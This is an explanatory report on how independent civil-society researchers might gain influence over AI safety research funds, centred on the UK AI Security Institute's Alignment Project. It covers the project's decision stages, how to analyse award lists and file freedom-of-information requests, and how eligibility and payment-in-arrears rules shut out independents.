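# How independent civil-society researchers can gain a voice in allocating AI safety research funds

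## What an AI safety research fund decides, and who decides it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, defences against attackers, and alignment research. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment research as the study of how to make AI systems that do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee and control. AISI is a research body and grant-maker within the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

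Governments, AI companies and foundations all pay for AI safety research. A public fund spends taxpayers' money under government grant rules. A pooled fund combines contributions from several donors and awards grants through a shared process. In both kinds of fund, a small number of officials, advisers and reviewers choose who gets the money.

Civil society means the organisations and people who act for a public purpose outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and non-profit research groups. An independent researcher works alone or in a small non-profit, rather than for a government, AI company or university. The two groups overlap, but their interests in a fund can differ. A campaign group may care a good deal about which risks the grants address even if it never wants one, while a mathematician who works alone on alignment needs a grant but may have no opinion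 about the fund's direction.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project is a useful example because governments, companies and philanthropists all put money into it. AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15m. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that sum with two others. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, had announced £59m for its Safeguarded AI programme the year before. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had put about $12m into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It is also Transformer's main funder.)

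The public money at the launch came from AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder. The other initial backers were CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), Amazon Web Services, the AI company Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy joined them. The enlarged coalition added £12m, bringing the total to £27m, which paid for 60 projects.

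OpenAI supplied £5.6m, a little under half of the new money. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the grant as paying for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, and denies any influence on the selection. Some of the backing is not grant money. Amazon provides cloud computing, and private investors may offer companies venture capital in return for equity.

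By the definitions above, the Alignment Project is a pooled fund that contains a public fund. AISI leads the project, and its own share is taxpayers' money that comes with government terms. The other backers may set their own terms.

### Six decisions in one grant cycle

A fund has to decide on priorities, eligibility rules, scores, the final selection, grant terms and evaluation between the first draft of a call (the published invitation to apply) and the last report on the finished work. Different people usually make these decisions, so a researcher who wants influence needs to know which of them to approach.

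A fund first sets its priorities, which its staff normally write after talking to the donors and a few advisers. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a list of research areas and two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. AISI says the fund's advisers "guide the direction and research focus". Governance and policy research could qualify if it fitted the priorities, and AISI said it was open to topics outside the list. AISI decided whether a project was in scope when the applicant was unsure.

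Grant officers and lawyers mostly decide who is eligible for funding, though in a public fund government rules have already settled much of this. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), admitted universities, non-profits and companies, subject to checks on their finances and legal status. AISI and its partners kept the right to remove an applicant whose information did not satisfy them. The lead applicant also needed an employment contract with a host organisation, the legal entity that signs the grant agreement and receives the money.

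Outside experts, staff, or a mix of the two normally score proposals. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the first round of scoring to people it calls Research Sponsors. They read the expressions of interest, which were short first-stage applications. To advance, an application had to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work would produce something usable) and the team's capacity. Applications closed on 10 September 2025 and the guidance gave 17 September as the date for results, though the sponsors may have started on early applications before the deadline. Of more than 800 applications, 101 advanced. About seven in eight were therefore rejected before any independent panel saw them, and AISI had said in advance that it would not give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback.

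After that cut the Research Sponsors changed roles. They spent three or four weeks helping the shortlisted applicants to improve their methods and budgets, and AISI then kept them off the final panel, to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". A separate assessment panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations. The Selection Board Panel took the funding decisions. (In its February 2026 announcement AISI wrote of expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which looks like the same arrangement under another name.)

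The guidance also let each backer influence the final selection by reviewing applications and scoring them by its own criteria. It does not specify how much weight these scores carried against the panel's recommendation. Neither the guidance nor the clarification document names the members of the panel or the board, so an outsider can learn the steps an application went through but not whom to persuade.

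Other funders give the final choice to fewer people. ARIA's *Project review and selection process* (2024) assigns the final selection recommendations to programme directors, who are supposed to consider the whole portfolio as well as the merits of each proposal. They must justify their recommendations internally and withdraw where they have a conflict of interest. At Coefficient Giving, staff recommend grants to donors. The largest donor, Good Ventures, is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it sometimes declines their recommendations, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

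Legal and finance staff handle grant terms, which in a pooled fund can depend on which donor pays. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* states that AISI's own funding agreement is standard and non-negotiable, and that other backers may issue different terms. Two teams with identical scores could therefore receive quite different grants. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. It paid monthly in arrears, so recipients had to finance their work until the payment arrived, though a single advance payment was possible in exceptional cases. Recipients kept their intellectual property but had to license it to the project, and restrictions on publication would depend on the source of the money and the type of project.

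The last decision is whether the recipient spent the money well, which the funder's staff usually judge. A Research Sponsor typically held monthly calls with each team, and the Alignment Project's staff review the final report to see whether the team delivered what it had agreed to. AISI's guidance does not provide for outside review of the fund's own choices, though a guide for applicants would be unlikely to mention one.

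### Four degrees of voice

A funder that reports having "involved" civil society in any of these decisions may mean one of four quite different things.

A fund may consult people, meaning that it asks for their views but remains free to ignore them. The Alignment Project's expert advisers seem to have this degree of voice, since AISI describes them as guiding the fund's direction and mentions no vote on awards. Applicants, whose questions AISI took until 13 August 2025, had less voice. AISI published its answers, but the call was already open, so the answers explained rules that the applicants had no part in writing.

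People who score applications have more power because their scores determine which proposals go forward, but someone else can still overrule them. The Alignment Project's assessment panel was in this position.

Members of the Selection Board Panel had a vote on awards, and so a direct share in the decision. How much influence one vote carries depends on the size of the board and how often its members disagree.

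The fourth degree is control of a budget. A regrantor is a person to whom a donor gives a budget and the authority to award or recommend grants from it, and may not need any colleague's agreement. Organisations can play the same role. Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research, received $160m from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. The base grant of $108m includes "a small regranting budget", according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution plans to spend this budget on alignment research by others and on infrastructure that the field shares. Resolution is part of civil society under the definition above, so civil-society organisations can control grant budgets. But it is not a typical example, because it aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its founding, and few non-profits plan to grow that large so soon.

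Each of these degrees is formally stronger than the one before, but may not give a researcher more influence in practice. In the Alignment Project, the first-stage scorers and the eligibility checks together removed about 700 applications, and the panel and board removed about 40 more. An independent researcher might therefore have more influence as a scorer than with one vote on the board. Neither position would have given that researcher any say over the criteria.

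### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised that applications for the next round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the same date. By August the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, listed applications as closed. AISI wrote there that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run "further academic grant programs".

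The page gives no reason. One guess is that the people who ran the fund had left. Resolution's founding team comes partly from AISI's Alignment Team, which had managed the Alignment Project, and includes Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the new organisation to June, between the promise and its withdrawal, which is consistent with this explanation.

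For researchers outside universities, the word "academic" may matter more than the delay. AISI's rules for the first round defined an academic institution as one that can receive money from its country's main research funding agency, and listed non-profits separately. If AISI uses the word in that sense, its next programmes will exclude most of civil society, but it may well be using the word loosely. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes an older scheme, the Challenge Fund, which took applications from both universities and non-profits. Which sense AISI means won't be clear until it publishes the rules of the next call.

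AISI has since received more money. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, published *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts the package at around £600m, with an extra £120m for AISI. The £120m is meant to develop standards that guard against the risks of AI, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. That could include grants to outsiders, but the press accounts mention none, and AISI's front page featured no new call on 12 October. The same Budget contains a £25m AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists under a separate cyber defence programme. Its name resembles that of AISI's Challenge Fund, but it is meant to support British innovation in cyber defence.

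Whoever controls the budget decides whether to hold a funding round at all. A seat on the selection board therefore gives a researcher no influence in a year without a round.

### The main funders in late 2026

The sums that funders publish are hard to compare because some are programme totals and others are the size of one award. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported a total of £5m for AISI's Challenge Fund. Ohio State's *Event Recap* gives the range of single awards in a 2026 call on AI interpretability from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. That call sought methods to detect and correct deceptive behaviour in language models. Canada's public contribution went through the Alignment Project, and CIFAR publicised AISI's call on its own site.

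| Funder | Amount | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | £27m in the first round | February 2026 | Selection Board Panel, on the advice of an assessment panel; backers may add their own scores |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | £5m; up to £200,000 a project | March 2025 | AISI |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | 2024 | Programme directors make the final recommendations |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | July 2026 | Staff normally recommend; donors can decline |
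| Resolution, regranting | A small part of its $108m base grant | July 2026 | Resolution |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI interpretability | $300,000 to $1m an award | Call closed May 2026 | Schmidt Sciences |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | A share of the Alignment Project's £27m | From July 2025 | The Alignment Project's panel and board |

Several other bodies fund AI safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, is another funder. In the United States and the European Union, researchers can also apply to general science funders such as the National Science Foundation and the European Research Council.

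Coefficient Giving's commitment to one organisation is much larger than most of the other sums in the table. It is more than four times the £27m (about $36m at the October 2026 exchange rate) that AISI's coalition spread over 60 projects through the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures account for a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy, and that it was slow to see the rising value of technical safety work. It wants other funders to correct its blind spots, but its article proposes more donors and offers outside researchers no place in its own decisions. It advises more than 20 individual donors and generally prefers this to setting up pooled funds. A donor who follows such advice need not publish a funding call or convene a panel. If the donor does neither, independent researchers have no formal process to join.

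## Finding out whether a fund favours universities and state bodies

A fund favours universities and state bodies if it accepts their applications more often than comparable ones from elsewhere. To test for this, a researcher gets the list of awards, classifies the lead recipient of each, adds up the number and value of awards to each type of recipient, and compares the result with the pool of applicants. The first three steps are usually quick, but the comparison is harder because funders publish very little about the applicants they reject.

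### Classifying the recipients

The lead recipient is the organisation that the fund names first on an award, normally the host organisation. The categories should be chosen before looking at the list, so that awkward cases do not influence the choice. *How Does National Scientific Funding Support Emerging Interdisciplinary Research*, a comparison of American and Chinese grants for work on big data, sorts recipients into universities, independent non-profit research institutes, corporations, and others, including individuals and hospitals. For AI safety funds, this scheme needs separate categories for state bodies and for individuals. Universities should be counted separately from non-profits even in Britain, where most universities are legally charities, because otherwise almost any research fund would appear to give a large share of its money to civil society.

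The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, paid for research on protecting hospitals, banks, transport and similar systems from AI risks. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* names the project leads and organisations for all 20 awards, each worth up to £200,000. A university is listed first for 17 of them. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive (the state regulator of workplace safety) and Newton's Tree, a health technology company.

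The Turing Institute is hard to classify because it is legally a charity, but universities and a government research council set it up as Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Civil society led one award or none, depending on how the institute is classified. King's College London shares one project with two companies, and Oxford shares another with McGill University and Mila, a non-profit AI institute in Quebec. If partners are counted as well as leaders, non-profits took part in at most two projects, and the list does not show how the partners divided the money.

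A project's topic is a poor guide to who received the grant. For example, AISI's summary of the portfolio mentions training on AI risk for union workers, but no union leads a project. The announcement does not list the amount of each grant, so it can be used to count the grants each type of recipient received, but not to compare the sums. Given the cap, the total cannot have exceeded £4m.

The AI Safety Fund has a different set of recipients. AI developers and foundations paid for it, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed it since the Meridian Institute announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 awards of December 2025, which total more than $5m and were chosen over some 90 other proposals. Four went to universities (the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto) and two to companies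 (Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights). The other five recipients look like non-profits: Apollo Research, the Institute for Decentralized AI, FAR.AI, FutureHouse and SecureBio. The announcement does not give their legal status, and the "Inc." after FutureHouse's name does not show which it is, since American non-profits and companies both use it. A careful count would check each of the five against a charity register or tax filing.

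For the Alignment Project, a proper count needs the full list of awardees, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) links to from its announcement. Descriptions of single awards are a weak substitute. AISI described one award to LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one to a team led by economists at Yale and MIT, and one to two researchers at Stanford. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced one that will pay five researchers for two years. Of these six awards, one went to a non-profit, two to universities and three to research institutes, whose staff often also hold university posts. The six are not a random sample of the 60 awards. AISI chose its three to show the range of the portfolio, and the other three were announced by organisations with press offices, whereas lone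 researchers are the least likely winners to issue a press release.

Philanthropic money goes to non-profits much more often. One page of 25 AI grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), several with 2025 in their titles, lists 16 to non-profits and seven to universities. The other two are $680,000 to Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and $20,000 in hackathon prizes with no organisation named. The page gives the amount of every grant except one to a university, so researchers can also compare how much money each group received.

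| Lead recipient | AISI systemic safety grants | AI Safety Fund | Open Philanthropy, by number | Open Philanthropy, by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 17 | 4 | 7 | $11.4m |
| State body | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Non-profit | 1 (the Turing Institute) | 5 (apparent) | 16 | $15.8m |
| Company | 1 | 2 | 0 | $0 |
| Named individual or no organisation | 0 | 0 | 2 | $0.7m |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 25 | $27.9m |

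Non-profits received 64% of Open Philanthropy's grants and universities 28%, but their shares of the money were 57% and 41%. The average university grant with a known amount was about $1.9m, nearly twice the non-profit average, and the largest grant on the page was $5.4m to Oxford. Counting grants alone would have overstated how much the funder favoured non-profits.

Two cases on the page are hard to classify. Kang's grant is in his own name, but he works for a university, so he is not an independent researcher in the sense used here. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, received $59,400 for the InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. The same page lists a $775,000 grant made directly to the university for that laboratory. A researcher who classifies grants by legal recipient will count the $59,400 as non-profit money and the $775,000 as university money,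 although both support the same group.

The tendency to fund universities varies by type of funder, but part of the difference comes from what each funder was paying for. Open Philanthropy's page includes grants for advocacy, fellowships, bootcamps and running costs, while AISI funded research projects. The AI Safety Fund also funded research but apparently chose more non-profits than universities, which suggests that the type of funder matters too, although eleven awards are thin evidence for that.

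The high share of non-profits offers independent researchers little reassurance, because none of the 56 awards in the table clearly went to a person who works alone. Some awards may have reached such people indirectly, through a regrantor or a fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that hosts outside projects, usually for a fee), in which case the list shows the intermediary's name.

### What an award list cannot show

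Universities won 17 of the 20 awards in the systemic safety scheme. Whether this shows favouritism depends on what share of the applications they submitted. If it was 85%, they won exactly their share. AISI has said that the 300-odd applications came from universities, businesses and non-profits, but not how many came from each.

How well luck explains the result depends heavily on the unknown share of applications that came from universities. If AISI had picked winners at random and 70% of applications came from universities, everyone else would win three awards or fewer about 11% of the time, which is unremarkable. If only 60% did, the chance would fall below 2%, and luck would be a poor explanation.

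Only geographic figures are public for both applicants and winners. The Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and according to DSIT its awards went to projects in eight. The drop may partly reflect how few applications some countries sent. At the overall success rate of 7.5%, a country that sent five applications would most likely win none, and many of the 42 may have sent fewer than five. The donors' rules may also have played a part. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects received their money, up to $165,000 a year each, through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. If other donors also preferred to fund researchers in their own countries, the distribution of awards would partly reflect where the donors were based.

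Indices of concentration do not solve the problem either. The comparison of American and Chinese grants uses a normalised Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every recipient organisation gets the same amount and 1 when one of them gets everything. Rank the *n* recipient organisations from smallest to largest, and let *x*ᵢ be the number of grants (or the sum of money) that goes to the organisation at rank *i*. Then

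G = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ ÷ ((*n* − 1)Σ*x*ᵢ)

In AISI's systemic safety scheme, 16 organisations led the 20 projects. Oxford led three, Edinburgh and King's College London led two each, and the other 13 led one each. The formula gives 0.18, which is low, so the grants were spread quite evenly. But almost all of them went to universities. An index like this measures only whether a few organisations dominate, so it would still be 0.18 if all 16 had been campaign groups.

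### Asking for the applicant numbers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the missing figures. Its clarification document for the Alignment Project includes a question from someone at a university about which "application type" to choose, so the form evidently asked for one. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers its records.

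Anyone can make a written request under the Act, giving a name and an address for the reply. The department must normally answer within 20 working days, though it may take longer if it has to weigh the public interest in releasing exempt information. It can refuse if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which is 24 hours of staff time at the £25 an hour set by the regulations. For public bodies outside central government, such as UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the limit is £450, or 18 hours.

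These limits should shape the request. If staff had to open and classify each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications by hand, 24 hours would allow 1.8 minutes for each, and DSIT could reasonably refuse. If the type is a field in a database, the same count takes minutes. A request should therefore use the fund's own categories, even where they are imperfect. It might run like this:

> For each application type on the form for the first round of the Alignment Project, please give the number of applications received, ruled ineligible, shortlisted and funded, and the total amount awarded.

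The stages matter as much as the types, because different people decide at each stage. In the systemic safety scheme, more than 150 external reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. Two of UKRI's constituent bodies ran the evaluation, so a researcher could ask for the numbers from either UKRI or DSIT, which has the higher cost limit.

Public bodies often withhold very small counts in case they identify someone, and the number of independent researchers with an award may well be one or zero. A requester can ask the department to combine independents with non-profits if it won't release the separate figure. It is better to ask for this in the original request, because a department may add together the costs of similar requests that one person makes within 60 working days. After a refusal, the requester can ask for an internal review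 and then complain to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act.

The Freedom of Information Act does not cover every funder. Parliament exempted ARIA when it created the agency. Private bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and Coefficient Giving have no duty to answer requests, so a researcher can only ask them to share information voluntarily, or ask one of their public partners for the records of a joint fund.

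### A worked example

The following figures are hypothetical, apart from the totals, which are close to those of the Alignment Project. Suppose that DSIT sent this reply:

| | University | Non-profit | Independent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 600 | 160 | 40 | 800 |
| Shortlisted | 86 | 13 | 2 | 101 |
| Awards | 51 | 8 | 1 | 60 |
| Success rate (awards ÷ applications) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
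| Success-rate ratio, against universities | 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | – |

The success-rate ratio is one group's success rate divided by another's. For non-profits it is 5.0 ÷ 8.5, or 0.59, so a non-profit application was a little over half as likely to succeed as a university one. For independent researchers it is 2.5 ÷ 8.5, or 0.29.

A ratio of 0.29 is weak evidence of bias when it rests on a single award. If each of the 40 independent applications had the same 7.5% chance as any other, independents would expect three awards. The probability of no award is 0.925⁴⁰, about 4.4%, and the probability of exactly one is 40 × 0.075 × 0.925³⁹, about 14.3%. An even-handed fund would therefore produce a result this bad or worse for independents about 19% of the time, or roughly one round in five.

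A researcher can get a firmer answer by combining groups or by collecting data from more rounds. Non-profits and independents together won nine awards against an expected 15, and they would win nine or fewer by chance about 6% of the time. But the combined figure can hide differences between the two groups, which may face different obstacles. If three rounds produced the same figures, independents would have three awards from 120 applications against an expected nine, and the probability of so few by chance would fall below 2%. A researcher who files the same request after every round will eventually have a case if the fund keeps holding rounds.

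Shortlist figures show the stage at which a gap between applicants opens, which the totals can't show. In this example, 14% of university applications reached the shortlist, against 8% of those from non-profits and 5% of those from independents. The difference almost disappears after that, with the fund paying for 59% of the shortlisted university projects, 62% of those from non-profits and one of the two from independents. The selection panel would therefore bear little responsibility for the gap. Anyone who wanted to change the result would need to look at the eligibility checks and the first round of scoring rather than campaign for seats on the final board.

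### Evidence from science and health funding

The evidence reviewed here includes no comparable study of AI safety funds, so the best research on how grants accumulate comes from general science and health. Much of it concerns the "Matthew effect", the tendency of early success to bring later success regardless of merit.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main Dutch grant scheme for young scientists. The funder ranked applicants by score and gave grants to everyone above a cut-off. Bol and colleagues compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, whose proposals had scored almost the same. Within eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the original €250,000 award. The narrow winners had a 26% chance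 of winning a mid-career grant, compared with 10% for the narrow losers.

The winners had not become measurably better scientists, as Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in publications, citations or the h-index, a combined measure of both. A large part of the difference arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. The losers had mostly stayed in academic work and in the country, but many had stopped entering that competition.

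A larger replication found a smaller effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a preprint co-written by staff of Canadian and Luxembourg research funders, covers nearly 110,000 applications to 14 programmes in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners later won a bigger grant, against 15% of early losers. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. Early winners were again more likely to reapply, but their later applications did not get better review scores. If this holds generally, reviewers' deference to past winners matters less than Bol and colleagues' results first suggest, and discouraged applicants dropping out matters more.

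Both studies follow individual scientists, most of them in universities, so they do not measure whether funders prefer universities to non-profits. They do suggest that a small early disadvantage can last. Bol and colleagues recommend that funders show unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs nothing and might help. AISI gave unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project no individual feedback.

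The best evidence on institutions comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. Lauer and Roychowdhury, who both worked for the NIH and had its full records, examined its project grants from 1985 to 2020 in *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (2021). In 2020, 1,097 organisations received project grants. The top tenth of organisations had been getting about 70% of the money and the bottom half well under 5%. Medical schools and, to a lesser extent, hospitals received more than other types of organisation, but funding also varied widely within each type.

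The money was much less concentrated among individual scientists than among organisations. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that the top 1% of funded investigators received 11% of the money and the top 10% received 40%.

The NIH's history offers little evidence that a growing fund spreads its money more widely. Funding inequality among its investigators rose after Congress began to double the budget in 1998, and eased only modestly in the last years of the data. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* covers a single specialty in which funding more than doubled in real terms. The ten largest departments held between 54% and 61% of the money throughout, with no trend.

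Like the award lists of AI safety funds, these figures cover only awards, so they don't show whether the top medical schools simply submit more and better proposals. *Biases in grant proposal success rates, funding rates and award sizes* comes closer to what is needed because it separates a group's total funding into the number of applications, the success rate and the average award, which multiply to give the total. Across American states, NIH project funding per head between 2004 and 2013 varied more than a hundredfold, and the ten best-funded states received on average 19 times as much per head as the ten worst-funded. The study then compares the states' success rates and award sizes separately. The same breakdown would suit an AI safety fund, because a fund can accept two groups' applications at the same rate and still give one group much smaller grants. In the Alignment Project, where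 grants ran from £50,000 to £1m, differences in grant size could matter more than differences in success rate.

### Other explanations for a gap

Even a reliable success-rate ratio below 1 would not prove that reviewers prefer universities. Four other explanations deserve a test.

The ratio partly accounts for who applies, because it counts only applicants, but it misses those who did not apply. The AI Security Institute welcomed applications "from everyone" to the Alignment Project, including people new to the subject, but an organisation that reads the eligibility and payment rules and gives up never appears in the figures. A fund whose rules deter most non-profits could show a ratio of 1 because the few that applied were the ones most like universities. The number of applications from each group therefore matters as well as the rate.

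Universities may also have stronger track records. A researcher can check this by asking for the average review score of each type of applicant and comparing groups with similar scores. If non-profits with the same scores as universities win less often, the difference arises in the final selection. If non-profits have lower scores, the next step is to find out what the reviewers were scoring. In the Dutch results, applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost went on to publish equally well, which is a reason not to treat past grants as proof of ability.

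Team capacity is harder to separate from bias. The Alignment Project scored each team's ability to carry out its plan, and a fund that ignored this would waste money. But universities have finance offices, legal departments and staff whose job is writing applications, and a reviewer may mistake these for scientific ability. Comparing scores on each criterion would help to detect this. If non-profits score lower only on team capacity, and match other applicants on relevance and innovation, that suggests they need administrative help more than better ideas.

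The remaining possible explanation is the fund's choice of topics. AISI describes the Alignment Project's winners as working in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, subjects in which most specialists have university jobs. The AI Safety Fund asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, and several of its non-profit winners specialise in such tests. Comparing success rates within one topic removes this effect, but it does not show that the choice of topics was neutral, since a fund that asks for theorems will mostly get applications from mathematicians.

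The evidence so far clearly shows that AISI's systemic safety grants skew towards universities, but not why. Non-profits can evidently win a lot of AI safety money from foundations, and apparently also from a fund that companies pay for. This counts against a shortage of competent non-profits, but it is unclear whether many of them applied to AISI.

### Money that stays inside the institute

A count of grants covers only the money an institute gives away. Outside researchers cannot apply for the rest of its budget, which pays for its own staff and computing.

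The Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and the systemic safety grants together come to at most £36m, only part of which is taxpayers' money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited more than 100 technical staff. If we assume for illustration that each costs £150,000 a year, 100 of them would cost £30m over two years, before any spending on computing. That is close to the combined value of the three schemes. The true ratio could be quite different. To work it out, a researcher would need DSIT's totals for AISI's staff, computing, contracts and grants in the same financial year, and could request them under freedom of information.

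An institute has good reasons to do much of its work itself. AISI advertises priority access to leading AI models, which companies might not extend to dozens of outside groups. Its staff also need to know the field well enough to judge other people's proposals. The drawback for civil society is that in-house spending involves no call for proposals and no competition, so there is no success rate to measure. If AISI spent more on its own teams and less on grants, the success-rate ratio could stay the same while the money open to independent researchers shrank.

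## Eligibility and payment rules that shut out independent researchers

A fund's rules can deter independent researchers before anyone scores their proposals. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) describes a plan to draw on researchers in universities, industry labs and civil society, though universities ended up leading most of the projects. The Alignment Project also welcomes independent researchers, but several of its rules make it hard for them to take part.

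Most of these rules protect taxpayers' money, and a fund could not simply drop them. Other funders get much the same protection in ways that burden small recipients less.

### The employment contract

The Alignment Project's lead applicant must have an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the whole grant. The AI Security Institute applies this strictly to PhD students, who cannot lead a project unless the university employs them. On the same reading, neither self-employment nor an honorary post without a contract would qualify. Collaborators do not need such a contract and may be individual consultants. An independent researcher can therefore be paid to do much of the work, as long as someone employed by an eligible organisation leads the project.

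The AI Security Institute (AISI) nevertheless tells independent researchers that they can apply. According to its application page, it accepts applications from any "independent team worldwide", and its guidance gives "independent researcher" as an example of an applicant's organisational status. When asked about teams of one or two people, AISI said it might match them with a host organisation, case by case. It said it would "usually" do this for people thinking of leaving company jobs.

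These statements fit the employment rule only if the host is willing to hire the researcher, which is a much bigger commitment than handling a grant. AISI does not name any hosts or explain who would pay them. Read literally, the application process also requires a researcher to have a host before AISI can offer one. Applicants must confirm that they have authority to apply on behalf of an eligible organisation before they can reach the expression of interest, and the form then asks for the organisation's legal registration number.

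AISI may be more flexible in practice. When a PhD student leads a shortlisted application, AISI tells the team at the second stage to make an employed member the leader instead. It could give an independent researcher the same chance to fix the problem, but it has not promised to. Applicants should ask before the deadline for questions, which in 2025 was two weeks after the call opened.

Funders prefer to give money to an employer because it runs payroll and insurance, can discipline someone who misuses the money, and is still there if the researcher falls ill. A contract also makes it clearer who is liable for an accident. But a public funder can get most of these protections from an individual. Under ARIA's template *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a named person signs the agreement and owns the intellectual property that the project creates. An independent accountant or auditor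 must certify the spending every year. The researcher must keep receipts for seven years after the funding ends, and ARIA can audit them during that time. The researcher must also take out any insurance the project needs.

ARIA can recover mistaken payments as a civil debt. A university employee would not normally face that risk personally, so some researchers would still prefer to have a host institution. The template shows that a British public funder can write a grant to an individual, though not how many individuals ARIA has funded.

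AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also defines personnel costs as payroll costs, which leaves a self-employed person with no obvious way to charge for leading a project. Innovate UK, the arm of UKRI that funds business innovation, allows for this in its *Costs guidance for non-academic organisations*. Sole traders without a payroll can claim their own labour at £22 an hour, for up to 40 hours a week, if they keep timesheets and record the cost in their accounts. That comes to at most £880 a week, or about £46,000 a year. Many AI researchers could earn far more elsewhere, but a fixed rate is easy to audit.

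### Registration and financial checks

The host must be a registered legal entity. AISI verifies the registration, assesses the organisation's finances and checks it with Spotlight, the government's screening tool for grant applicants. It rejects organisations that look financially unstable or pose a risk of fraud. Researchers who work together informally have no registration number to give. If they set up a charity, they will have a number but no past accounts for AISI to assess. AISI's answers to applicants give no minimum for an organisation's income, reserves or age.

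A small non-profit that offers goods or services on a market, for example by testing AI models for paying clients, may count as an "enterprise" under the Subsidy Control Act 2022. It may then be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain small subsidies over three financial years. AISI says this limit generally does not apply to universities and non-profits, but an organisation with commercial income should ask whether the limit applies to it.

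Screening for fraud makes sense, but the test of financial health partly duplicates the protection a fund gets from paying in arrears. If a host goes bankrupt partway through a project, a fund that pays only for completed work loses little money, though the project may not be finished. A fund could relax the financial test for small recipients that accept payment in arrears, or apply the full test and pay them in advance. The Alignment Project normally applies the test and also pays in arrears.

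### Payment in arrears

DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* is the standard contract for the Alignment Project grants that the department itself funds. Recipients must pay for each month's work before they can claim the money back. They submit the claim by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it.

A hypothetical project costs £120,000 over 12 months, or £10,000 a month. The researcher claims at the end of each month and receives the money one month later.

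| End of month | Spent so far | Received before that day's payment | Gap to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
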